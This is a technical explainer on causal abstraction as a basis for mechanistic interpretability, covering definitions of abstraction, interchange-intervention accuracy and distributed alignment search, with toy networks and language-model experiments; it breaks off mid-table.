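# Causal abstraction as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability

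## When a simple causal model truthfully describes a detailed one

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of the relation between two causal models of the same system, one detailed and one simple. It gives conditions under which the simple model truthfully describes the detailed one, based on what happens in each model when someone changes a part of it. Researchers have used the theory to study weather patterns and human brains. They have also proposed it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the algorithm that its internal parts carry out.

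Neural networks are an unusual case of this problem because nothing about them is hidden, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) starts from this fact. Anyone with a copy of a network can account for every output in terms of its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and its activations (the numbers its neurons take on for a given input). This account is complete, but a human reader learns almost nothing from it. A short algorithm would be readable, but many algorithms produce the same outputs, and a readable one may have no connection with the network's inner workings. The problem is to say what would make one of these algorithms a true description of the network.

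### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. Two variables record whether each bulb is lit. A third records whether the room is light, and its rule is "bulb 1, or bulb 2, or daylight". Daylight and whatever turns the bulbs on come from outside the model. Such inputs are called exogenous variables, and one full assignment of values to them is a context.

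An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value instead of the value its rule would give. Setting the first bulb's variable to 0, written $do(B_1=0)$, corresponds to unscrewing the bulb. Removing bulbs can darken the room, but darkening the room by other means does not change the bulbs. Rubenstein and colleagues also attach to each model a list of allowed interventions. In their room, someone can remove the bulbs but cannot reach the switch or hang a curtain. Much of the later dispute is about this list.

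A neural network fits this format directly. Its variables are the activations, and each neuron's rule is a weighted sum of earlier activations passed through a simple fixed function. To intervene, a researcher overwrites an activation mid-run and lets the later layers compute from the new value. Meteorologists and economists can't intervene this precisely on the systems they study. But a concept rarely has a neuron to itself. It may be spread over many neurons, each of which also helps represent other concepts.

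### Exact transformation

Rubenstein and colleagues proposed the first of the definitions that matter here. It uses two maps. The state map $\tau$ takes a complete setting of the low-level variables and returns a setting of the high-level ones, as when the motions of all the molecules in a gas determine its temperature and pressure. The intervention map $\omega$ takes each allowed low-level intervention to a high-level one. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if two routes always lead to the same result. On one route, a researcher intervenes in the detailed model, lets it run and translates the outcome with $\tau$. On the other, the researcher translates the intervention with $\omega$ and runs the simple model. Since the models may involve chance, the results to compare are probability distributions:

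$$\tau\big(P_L^{\,do(i)}\big) = P_H^{\,do(\omega(i))} \quad \text{for every allowed low-level intervention } i.$$

For a network, which has no randomness, Geiger and colleagues write the same condition as $\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})$, where Solve gives the values that all the variables settle to. The equation either holds or fails, so experimenters who expect imperfect matches count how often it holds.

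The map $\omega$ must satisfy two conditions. First, every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart; otherwise the simple model would describe manipulations that nobody could carry out. Second, $\omega$ must preserve order. If one low-level intervention extends another, by setting the same variables to the same values plus others, their translations must be related in the same way. Rubenstein and colleagues give an example that violates the second condition. Let $X_1$ equal 1 unless an intervention changes it, and let the high-level variable be $Y = X_1 + X_2$. Setting $X_2$ to 0 makes $Y$ equal 1, and setting $X_1$ to 0 as well makes $Y$ equal 0. A map that sends the first intervention to $do(Y=1)$ and the second to $do(Y=0)$ gets every distribution right, but it does not preserve order, because the second intervention extends the first in the detailed model and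 contradicts it in the simple one.

An example from medicine shows how a simple causal model can fail to describe a detailed one. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced it. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so raising total cholesterol has no definite effect on heart disease. No rule that computes heart disease from the total can match both diets, so the model with total cholesterol is not an exact transformation of the model with LDL and HDL.

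Rubenstein and colleagues prove a condition under which adding variables together is legitimate. Their detailed model has $n$ causes $W_j$ and $m$ effects $Z_i$, with $Z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}W_j$ plus noise, and allows only interventions that set all the causes at once, all the effects at once, or both. If every column of $A$ has the same sum $a$, then a model with only the average cause $\hat W$ and the average effect $\hat Z$ is an exact transformation of the detailed one, with $\hat Z = \frac{an}{m}\hat W$ plus noise. Each column sum is one cause's total effect on all the $Z_i$, so when the sums are equal, a given change in $\hat W$ changes $\hat Z$ by the same amount whichever causes changed. LDL and HDL fail the condition because they have opposite effects.

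### Why exactness lets too much through

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) accepted the idea of comparing interventions but argued that exact transformation treats too many differences between models as inessential. Their first counterexample works for any two models, even unrelated ones. Each model has a single context that occurs with certainty, the only allowed intervention is doing nothing, and $\tau$ maps every state of one model to the single outcome of the other. Both routes then trivially agree, so each model is an exact transformation of the other.

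Beckers and Halpern's first repair is the uniform transformation, which requires a match for every probability distribution over low-level contexts. They prove that this is equivalent to having a map from low-level contexts to high-level contexts under which the two routes agree in each context. The repair rules out agreement that depends on a convenient choice of probabilities. Suppose that a low-level variable copies an outside input while its high-level counterpart is always 0. The two agree if the input is certain to be 0, but not if it can be 1. As worded, the repair does not rule out their pair of unrelated models, although Beckers and Halpern state that it does. A $\tau$ that sends everything to one outcome does so whatever the probabilities are. Only a later requirement, that $\tau$ reach every high-level state, rules out the pair.

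The next counterexample holds even under the uniform definition. Two models share the binary variables $X_1$ and $X_2$. In the first, $X_2$ copies $X_1$; in the second, $X_2$ has its own outside input and ignores $X_1$. The first model allows only interventions that set $X_1$, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. Let $\tau$ leave states unchanged, and let $\omega$ pair "set $X_1$ to 1" with "set both to 1". Both variables end up at 1 in either model, and the pairing also works in reverse. So each model is a transformation of the other under every distribution, even though $X_1$ causes $X_2$ only in the first.

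The problem here is that $\omega$ can be chosen independently of $\tau$, so Beckers and Halpern's $\tau$-abstraction derives $\omega$ from $\tau$. A low-level intervention fixes some variables and leaves a certain set of states possible. If $\tau$ maps that set exactly onto the set of states that some high-level intervention leaves possible, the low-level intervention translates into that high-level one. Otherwise it has no translation. With an unchanged state map, "set $X_1$ to 1" can now translate only into itself, and the trick fails. The definition also requires $\tau$ to be surjective, that is, to reach every high-level state. This excludes a supposedly high-level model that is more detailed than the low-level one, such as a copy of it with an extra switch that $\tau$ always maps to on. Nothing in the low-level model would correspond to the copy's behavior with the switch off.

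A modeller can still choose a list of allowed interventions that makes an abstraction look good. Strong abstraction removes that choice by allowing every low-level intervention that has a translation and requiring every conceivable high-level intervention to be the translation of at least one of them. Beckers and Halpern illustrate the second requirement with a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels. Suppose one high-level variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two counts can never differ by more than 2,500, and a high-level intervention that sets them further apart is not the translation of any low-level intervention. The pair of counts is therefore a $\tau$-abstraction of the grid but not a strong one, whereas a single count over the whole grid would be strong.

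Constructive abstraction, the last in the series, also requires each high-level variable to be computed from its own separate group of low-level variables. The high-level model may ignore one leftover group. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) observes that exactness guarantees agreement under interventions but does not determine where in the low-level model each high-level variable is represented. This makes the added condition the most important one for networks, because a researcher who claims that a network keeps track of some quantity needs to know which activations to overwrite to change it.

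Beckers and Halpern guessed that constructive abstraction would arise most often in practice, and *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) describes it as the most common type. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2024) proves an equivalence between constructive abstractions, cluster graphs (which merge groups of nodes and keep the arrows between groups) and a class of abstractions that other researchers had defined using separate maps for variables and values.

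### What the strict definitions exclude

Strict definitions can exclude abstractions that most people would accept, as Beckers and Halpern's own example shows. The low-level model describes an object above the ground by its velocity $v$, height $h$ and mass $m$. The high-level model has only kinetic energy, $\frac12 mv^2$, and potential energy, $9.81mh$. If an intervention fixes only the mass, velocity and height remain free, so the two energies can still take any values, and the rule for deriving $\omega$ maps the intervention to an empty one. Yet changing the mass does change the energies. For example, at $v = h = 1$ they are $0.5m$ and $9.81m$. Strong abstraction fails because the high-level model cannot give a different answer for each mass when the high-level intervention is always empty. If the only interventions allowed are those that set all three quantities together, the energies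 become a $\tau$-abstraction again. They can never be a constructive one, since mass enters both.

Taken literally, the same rule fails even for the averages that Rubenstein and colleagues showed to be valid, which Beckers and Halpern count as constructive. Fixing one of several causes still lets their average take any value, so the rule translates this intervention as "do nothing" too, even though it shifts the average. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* avoids the problem by translating only interventions that set a complete group, which is also the sensible way to read the rule for networks.

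In *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces*, Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf (2024) argue that the original criticism does not apply in their framework. A causal space lists the effects of interventions directly instead of deriving them from structural rules. It has one family of probability distributions for each set of variables that someone might set, and no intervention can be left off the list. It specifies the probabilities without any intervention separately. Consistency between two causal spaces must hold for every value of the variables, whatever those separate probabilities are, so a lopsided distribution cannot hide a mismatch.

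In one of Buchholz and colleagues' examples, $Y_1 = 3X_1 + X_2$ and $Y_2 = X_2$, each with added noise. The high-level variables are $X = X_1 + X_2$ and $Y = Y_1 + 2Y_2$, which gives $Y = 3X$ plus noise. The weights in $Y$ give $X_1$ and $X_2$ equal effects on it, as the column condition requires. But the reply is a limited defence of exact transformation, because Buchholz and colleagues assign each low-level variable to at most one high-level variable and let the high-level variable depend only on those assigned to it. Their definition therefore already includes the groups of constructive abstraction, and Rubenstein and colleagues' original definition is still as permissive as before.

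A second debate concerns how much the two strictest notions, strong and constructive abstraction, differ. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is also constructive, given "a few minor technical conditions". *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) rebuilds the theory in category theory, the general mathematics of structures and the maps between them, and gives two examples of abstractions that it calls strong but not constructive. It does not prove that the examples are strong, and they appear not to be under Beckers and Halpern's definition.

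In the first example, two low-level variables jointly store two concepts along directions tilted against the axes, say $A = X_1 + X_2$ and $B = X_1 - X_2$. Fixing only $X_1$ confines $A$ and $B$ to a slanted line, which no high-level intervention does. Only low-level interventions that set both variables or neither have high-level counterparts. Setting $A$ while leaving $B$ free therefore has no low-level counterpart, which strong abstraction requires. The second example puts three concepts into a two-dimensional space. A linear $\tau$ from that space can't reach every combination of three values, so it is not surjective. Both examples become reasonable if interventions may act on directions as well as on single variables. That extension is useful for networks, but it changes the definition and leaves Beckers and Halpern's conjecture unresolved.

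Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, add that Englberger and Dhami's definition needs a correction. Once corrected, it matches a notion stricter than constructive abstraction. This stricter notion requires each separate rule of the high-level model, as well as that model's overall response to interventions, to correspond to a piece of the low-level model. Lorenz and Tull also report that researchers have not agreed on which notion suits which situation.

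### Building a simple model in three operations

For networks, Geiger and colleagues choose constructive abstraction and organise it around an alignment, which pairs each high-level variable with a group of low-level variables and maps the group's values to the variable's values. (This is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.) They prove that any alignment breaks down into three operations. The first drops the variables that the high-level model ignores and connects their causes directly to their effects. The second merges each remaining group into one variable. The third merges values, so that several low-level settings count as one high-level value.

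Merging values often makes an explanation better. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, because it would have pecked at scarlet too. But merging values can also destroy a causal model. In another of their examples, $X$ is 0 or 1 and $Y$ is $X + 2$. If the two values of $X$ are merged, the high-level model can no longer determine whether $Y$ is 2 or 3. This is a minimal case of the cholesterol mistake, and it shows that specifying an alignment does not guarantee an abstraction.

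Their worked example is a tiny network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. It has three hidden neurons, each of which replaces a negative result with 0:

$$Y_1 = \max(0,\,x_1 - x_2), \quad Y_2 = \max(0,\,x_2 - x_1), \quad Y_3 = x_1 + x_2,$$

and the output is $Z = \frac12(Y_1 + Y_2 + Y_3)$. On the input (5, 3) the neurons hold 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. First, drop $Y_3$, so that $Z$ draws on the inputs directly. Next, merge $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ into a single variable whose value is a pair of numbers. Finally, merge the values of that pair into a yes-or-no flag for whether $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$. The result is an algorithm that anyone can read: compare the two numbers, then output $x_1$ if the flag is yes and $x_2$ if it is no.

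Geiger and colleagues present this algorithm as a constructive abstraction of the network. It gives the right output on every input but fails under intervention. For example, we can run the network on (5, 3) and overwrite $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ with 0 and 2, the values they take on the input (3, 5). Experimenters use this kind of swap, called an interchange intervention, on real networks. The swap changes the flag to "no", so the algorithm predicts an output of 3, but the network outputs $\frac12(0 + 2 + 8) = 5$.

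We can correct the account by instead merging the pair into its sum, which equals the distance between the two inputs in an undisturbed run. The output is then half of $x_1 + x_2$ plus half of the pair's sum. This algorithm predicts 5 after the swap, and it agrees with the network whatever values the pair is set to. Both algorithms compute the maximum of two numbers, but this network does so by adding half the distance between its inputs to their midpoint, without ever choosing between the inputs.

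## Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

The swap that ruled out the first account of the maximum network is the standard experiment of causal abstraction. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $x+y$, stores the result in some group of neurons, and then adds $z$. An interchange intervention tests this in four steps:

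1. Run the network on a source input, say (4, 5, 6), and record the activations of the chosen group.
2. Run the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the group with the recorded activations and let the later layers compute from them.
3. Make the same change in the algorithm. Run it on the base input with $x+y$ set to its value on the source input, which is 9. The algorithm outputs $9+3=12$.
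4. Compare the two outputs.

If the network also outputs 12, the hypothesis has passed one test. An output of 6 would suggest that the group has no effect on the sum, and an output of 15 would suggest that the group already includes $z$.

Experimenters don't know in advance which pattern of activations stands for 9, but if the hypothesis is right, they can get one by recording the activations from a real source run. They only have to specify which group of neurons corresponds to which variable. This method tests only patterns that some input produces.

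Researchers repeat the swap over many pairs of inputs and report how often the outputs agree. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. In the notation used earlier for exact transformation, Geiger and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i\sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\mathrm{out}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i))\big)=\mathrm{out}\big(\mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})\big)\big\}\Big].$$

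$P$ is the distribution from which the experimenter draws swaps, "out" denotes the output variable, and the bracket equals 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they don't. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is just how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that many researchers call this operation activation patching. Activation patching is usually scored differently from IIA. Researchers often run a model on a corrupted prompt, restore some activations from a clean prompt, and measure how much of the clean behaviour returns. A high score means that the restored activations matter for that behaviour. IIA also requires researchers to predict the output after each swap, so it tests a claim about what the activations represent.

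### A network small enough to check completely

Geiger and colleagues give an example with only 16 possible inputs. Four binary numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ go in, and the network must say whether "$a=b$" and "$c=d$" have the same truth value. The obvious algorithm makes the two comparisons and then compares the results. The network's first hidden layer has four units:

$$h_1=\max(0,a-b),\quad h_2=\max(0,b-a),\quad h_3=\max(0,c-d),\quad h_4=\max(0,d-c).$$

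In an undisturbed run $h_1+h_2$ equals $|a-b|$, and $h_3+h_4$ equals $|c-d|$. A second hidden layer combines these sums, and the output is

$$y=\max\big(0,\ \big||a-b|-|c-d|\big|-0.99|a-b|-0.99|c-d|\big),$$

where 0 means True and anything above 0 means False. If exactly one pair differs, $y$ is 0.01. Otherwise it is 0.

Suppose the variable "$a=b$" corresponds to the first two hidden units. On the base input (0, 0, 0, 1), the first pair is equal and the second is not, so the network outputs 0.01, which means False. On the source input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first two units hold 1 and 0. Copying these values into the base run makes both pairs count as different. The output becomes $\max(0,\,0-0.99-0.99)=0$, which means True, and the algorithm also gives True. The network and the algorithm agree for all 256 combinations of base and source, so the IIA for this variable is 1. They agree because the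 copied units always add up to 1 if the source pair differs and to 0 if it does not.

Now pair "$a=b$" with the first hidden unit alone. The network and the algorithm are the same as before and still agree on every ordinary input, but many swaps now fail. Only the values of $a$ and $b$ in the two inputs affect whether a swap succeeds, which leaves 16 cases:

| Base $(a,b)$ | Source (0,0) | Source (1,1) | Source (1,0) | Source (0,1) |
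|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | agree | agree | agree | differ |
| (1,1) | agree | agree | agree | differ |
| (1,0) | agree | agree | agree | differ |
| (0,1) | differ | differ | agree | agree |

The first three rows contribute nine agreements in total and the last row contributes two, so IIA falls to 11/16, or about 0.69. The failures occur because the first unit holds 0 both when $a$ and $b$ are equal and when $a=0$ and $b=1$, so the later layers cannot distinguish these cases from its value alone. Also, when the base has $a=0$ and $b=1$, the second unit stays at 1 whatever the experimenter copies into the first.

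A score of 0.69 is also less impressive than it looks. A unit with no effect would score 8/16, because half of the source pairs give the same answer to "$a=b$" as the base pair. Of the eight cases in which the swap should change the answer, the first unit gets four right, while a unit with no effect would get none.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, had proposed a stricter way to grade imperfect matches. They choose a distance between high-level states and take the largest distance that any allowed intervention produces in any context:

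$$d_\tau(L,H)=\min_{\tau_U}\ \max_{i,\,u}\ d\big(\tau(L(u,i)),\ H(\tau_U(u),\omega(i))\big),$$

where $\tau_U$ translates low-level contexts $u$ into high-level ones. If distance simply records whether two outputs differ, one failed swap is enough for the worst possible score of 1. Another version of their measure averages over contexts but still takes the worst intervention. In the table, the corresponding calculation is to average down each column and keep the worst one. The error is then 3/4, from the source (0,1), compared with 5/16 for the table as a whole.

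A worst-case measure gives a firm guarantee, but it can depend on an intervention that nobody would make. Beckers and colleagues point out that someone could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. They therefore also define a measure that weights each way of carrying out a high-level intervention by its probability. IIA is an average over the swaps the experimenter samples, so its value depends on which swaps they choose.

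### An early test on language

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues used swaps to study how networks decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The proposed algorithm works up a tree, finding the logical relation first between matching words, then between the phrases that contain them, and finally between the whole sentences. On the hardest version of the task, BERT, a pretrained language model, reached 88.5% accuracy after further training. An LSTM, an older type of network, reached 46.3% when trained from scratch.

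For each step of the tree, the researchers tested many locations in the network, running all one million swaps between 1,000 correctly answered examples at each location. They did not expect the algorithm to fit everywhere, so they searched for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the answer the algorithm predicted. They counted a set only if the algorithm predicted that at least one of its swaps would change the answer. BERT had a sizeable set for almost every step, and the LSTM's sets were much smaller. For example, the relation between the two object phrases matched best in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object.

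This was evidence that BERT partly followed the tree, but the training had encouraged it to. Alongside the full sentences, the researchers had trained both networks on pairs of phrases labelled with the relation at each step. Without these extra examples, BERT's accuracy fell to 54.5%. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether a network would learn to follow the tree on its own.

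The same study compared swaps with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. Probes could read the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location, but swaps showed that it affected the answer at only a few. The same difference appears in a tiny network whose three hidden units hold $x+y$, $x+y+z$ and $z$, with only the second connected to the output. A probe can read $x+y$ perfectly from the first unit, but swapping that unit's activation never changes the output.

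### Where a hypothesis holds and where it fails

An intermediate IIA could mean that a hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right for some inputs and wrong for the rest. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by sorting the inputs. They link two inputs if the swaps between them agree with the algorithm in both directions, then look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. In the small network, with "$a=b$" paired with the first unit alone, this procedure would pick out the 12 inputs that do not have $a=0$ and $b=1$, which are exactly the inputs for which the second unit stays at 0.

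Li and colleagues' simplest experiment used GPT-2 small, an early language model, which they trained to evaluate the formula $(o_1 \wedge o_2)\vee o_3$, where each $o$ is a comparison between two symbols in the prompt. They deliberately paired the final answer with a location where the network had not finished computing it, and got an IIA of about 0.78. In the group of inputs that worked, $o_1\wedge o_2$ was always false, so the final answer was $o_3$. The location stored only that part of the formula. If each comparison is true half the time, a location that stores only $o_3$ should have an IIA of 13/16, or about 0.81, which supports this reading. They then repeated the procedure for $o_1\wedge o_2$ and found $o_1$ at an earlier location, recovering the whole formula step by step.

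The second experiment tested a published hypothesis that language models find the right statement in a prompt by its position in the list. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from Google, read ten short statements about people filling containers with drinks and answered a question about one of them. Only 24% of pairs of inputs had a link. The group of inputs for which the hypothesis held consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, and the hypothesis failed for the six in between. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by checking each position separately. Li and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which new inputs would belong to the group where the hypothesis held. Within the group that a classifier selected, IIA was 90% when the classifier used position alone and 98% when it used features of the model's activations.

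In the third experiment, a method for isolating the language spoken in a city from other facts about it had an IIA of only 14.3% on new examples in Llama-3.1-8B. Sorting produced a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. These high figures are weak evidence that the method had found the language. Under the algorithm, swapping the language between two cities that share it changes nothing, so a location with no effect on the answer would also score well. Most swaps between cities with different languages, which are more informative, failed.

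Sorting helps repair a hypothesis, but someone must first supply the task and an initial hypothesis. The hypotheses in these experiments were also simple, and most had a single variable. With several interacting variables, small errors may add up until no large group remains.

### When different accounts pass the same test

More than one algorithm can have a perfect IIA for the same network. In the small network, a more detailed algorithm computes the difference $a-b$, which can be −1, 0 or 1, instead of checking whether $a$ equals $b$. It also scores 1 on the first two units. The two algorithms are compatible, since the simpler one merges −1 and 1 into a single value, "different".

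Geiger and colleagues describe a different system for the same task, with two internal variables. $D_1$ records whether $a=b$, $D_2$ records the final answer, and the output copies $D_2$. Overwriting $D_1$ has no effect on the output, so the system does not seem to compare two comparisons. But $D_1$ and $D_2$ have the same value exactly when $c=d$. If we describe the system using $D_1$ and a new variable that records whether $D_1$ and $D_2$ match, we get the algorithm that makes two comparisons and then compares them. In this description, changing "$a=b$" while holding "$c=d$" fixed means changing $D_1$ and $D_2$ together. Which algorithm the system runs therefore depends on whether we count that joint change as a single intervention. Researchers need to limit such redescriptions, because otherwise they can make almost any algorithm fit.

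Swaps can distinguish between algorithms that always give the same output for the same input. The formula $(o_1\wedge o_2)\vee o_3$ always has the same truth value as $(o_1\vee o_3)\wedge(o_2\vee o_3)$, so GPT-2's training examples fit both equally well. Only the first formula computes $o_1\wedge o_2$ as an intermediate step. Li and colleagues found a location in the network where the results of swapping $o_1\wedge o_2$ matched the first formula's predictions almost perfectly, and concluded that the network used that formula.

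The test can also be ambiguous when properties of the inputs always vary together. Suppose every test input of the small network has $b=0$. Then "$a=b$" and "$a=0$" are true in exactly the same runs, and an algorithm that uses either one scores 1 on the first two units. The first unit alone also scores 1, because the second is always 0. More swaps between inputs with $b=0$ would not distinguish the two algorithms, but adding a single input with $b=1$ would.

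Adding the missing inputs is easy in a toy network. In ordinary text, however, two properties may occur together in nearly every sentence, and a sentence written to separate them may be so odd that the network processes it differently. The experiment's results may then not apply to normal sentences.

### How far to trust a score

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty causal abstraction measures on ten systems whose workings were already known, including a gas of particles, a predator-prey population, and the MOS 6502 processor. For each system, they wrote a correct high-level account and several incorrect ones. Only measures based on interventions reliably separated the correct accounts from the incorrect ones.

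IIA did less well on six small cases that each contained a subtle flaw, detecting only two of the flaws. The causal abstraction error, a new measure from Méloux and colleagues, detected all six. It can set several variables at once, and it takes their values from the full range instead of copying them from other runs. It also checks that the parts of the system left out of the account have no influence, by overwriting them with random noise. Without this check, it missed two of the six flaws.

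The noise test does not suit every hypothesis. In the small network, everything that reaches the output passes through the second hidden layer, but the algorithm has no counterpart for that layer. Adding noise there would change the output and count against the algorithm, even though it is a correct constructive abstraction. The test makes sense when someone claims that the omitted parts do nothing, as researchers often claim when they attribute a behaviour to a small circuit, but it is too strict when those parts carry out steps that the algorithm does not list.

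Méloux and colleagues found that 30 interventions were enough to expose most of their incorrect hypotheses, but that the number needed is inversely proportional to how often a hypothesis fails. If a hypothesis fails on one swap in a thousand, an experimenter needs about 3,000 random swaps for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides margins of error for IIA and patching scores. With 1,000 random swaps, a simple formula gives a margin of about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence, but it assumes that the experimenter chose the number of swaps in advance. In practice, people watch the results come in and stop when they look convincing, which makes the usual margins too narrow. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often someone checks. A version that exploits low variation in the results needed 10 to 30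 times fewer runs than the simplest one. Searches need a further correction, such as dividing the permitted error rate by the number of locations, because the best of many locations will look good partly by luck.

Asiaee tried this on a well-studied behaviour of GPT-2 small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Restoring three of its attention heads, the components that move information between words, recovered about 96% of the clean behaviour. Asiaee needed 110 samples to establish that the true figure was at least 90%. This guarantee covers only how precisely a sample estimates the chosen score, and does not establish that the score is the right one or that the explanation captures the network's causal structure.

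The choice of swaps can change the measured agreement by far more than the margin of error. In another experiment, Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with smaller versions that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. These versions are not readable algorithms, but they were tested in the same way. The best one agreed with the full network 99% of the time when each swap replaced about a tenth of the kept units, but only 69% of the time when each swap replaced about half of them.

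## Finding variables that are spread over many neurons

In the toy networks above, each swap replaced whole neurons. Geiger and colleagues give another tiny network in which such swaps miss variables that are clearly there. It takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the input rotated by 20 degrees:

$$y_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ + x_2\sin 20^\circ,\qquad y_2 = -x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ.$$

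The output neuron computes roughly $1.28y_1 + 0.60y_2$, which undoes the rotation and equals $x_1+x_2$. The network outputs 1 if this sum is 2.

The obvious algorithm stores each bit in its own variable and checks that both are 1. Suppose we match the first bit's variable to $y_1$. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the algorithm predicts an output of 1. In the network, $y_1$ becomes 1.28 while $y_2$ stays at 0.94, so the sum is 2.20 and the output is 0. Over all 16 pairs of inputs, the algorithm predicts a 1 four times. The network outputs 1 in only one of those four cases, where both inputs are (1, 1) and the swap changes nothing. IIA is 13/16, barely above the 12/16 that a neuron with no effect would score, even though the two neurons together hold both bits exactly.

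### Changing coordinates before swapping

Rotating the layer back by 20 degrees before swapping fixes this. In the new coordinates, the first number is $x_1$ and the second is $x_2$. Copying the first coordinate from the source turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). After the layer is rotated forward again, the network outputs 1, as predicted. A function that rewrites a layer in new coordinates is called an alignment map. It must be invertible so that the experimenter can turn the altered coordinates back into activations.

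Geiger and colleagues prove that rewriting a causal model through any invertible map gives an exact transformation of it. This requires a broader notion of intervention. When the map mixes two neurons, setting the first new coordinate to 1 can change both neurons, by amounts that depend on the values they would otherwise have had. As with ordinary interventions, setting two different coordinates gives the same result in either order, and setting one coordinate twice leaves only the second value. An algorithm can then describe a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the rewritten network.

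The result now depends on which maps are allowed. Most researchers allow only linear ones, such as rotations. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store each concept along a direction in a layer's activation space, or in a subspace spanned by several directions. One reason to expect this is that each neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so later layers can easily read information stored this way.

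In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols non-linearly, with each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's order of magnitude. They knew of no pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. Even the circle on which some language models place the days of the week can fit in a two-dimensional linear subspace.

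### Learning the rotation

In the toy network we know the angle. In a layer with thousands of neurons, someone has to find the rotation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns it from examples:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many coordinates each variable of the algorithm will occupy.
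2. Start with a random rotation $R$ of the layer's activation space.
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate both sets of activations.
4. Copy the variable's coordinates from the source into the base, rotate back, and let the later layers compute an output.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and compute a loss that is large when the network gives the algorithm's output a low probability.
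6. Adjust $R$ slightly to reduce the loss, and repeat with new pairs.
7. Measure IIA on pairs that were not used in training.

If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations, the altered activations are

$$h' = R^{-1}\big((1-m)\circ Rh_b + m\circ Rh_s\big),$$

where $m$ is 1 for the variable's coordinates and 0 for the rest, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. Only $R$ changes during training, while the network's weights stay fixed. The remaining coordinates keep their base values and may still affect the output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a stricter hypothesis, in which the leftover coordinates hold only activity that has no effect on behaviour.

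On a network trained for the equality task from the previous section, DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 100% for the algorithm that makes two comparisons, whereas Geiger and colleagues had found no perfect match using whole neurons. They also trained a language model to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs from it by a single word. A variable recording whether one of the differing words entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", again had an IIA of 100%.

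These two perfect scores had different explanations. In the language model, Geiger and colleagues could split the subspace into one part for each word. Copying both words also copies the relation between them, so the swaps would succeed even if the model had not yet computed that relation. The researchers could not split the equality network's subspaces into one part for each object, which is better evidence that this network had computed the comparisons.

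### From small networks to Alpaca

With DAS, researchers have to guess the size of the subspace. Trying every size for a layer of 1,024 neurons would take 1,024 separate runs. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) removed the need for this search with Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. Boundless DAS replaces the zeros and ones in $m$ with weights that fall off smoothly at an adjustable boundary. Training gradually sharpens the boundary until every weight is close to 0 or 1.

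They applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave two prices and an amount, and told the model to say yes only if the amount lay between the prices. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

| Algorithm | What its internal variables record | IIA, random rotation | Best IIA, learned rotation |
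|---|---|---|---|
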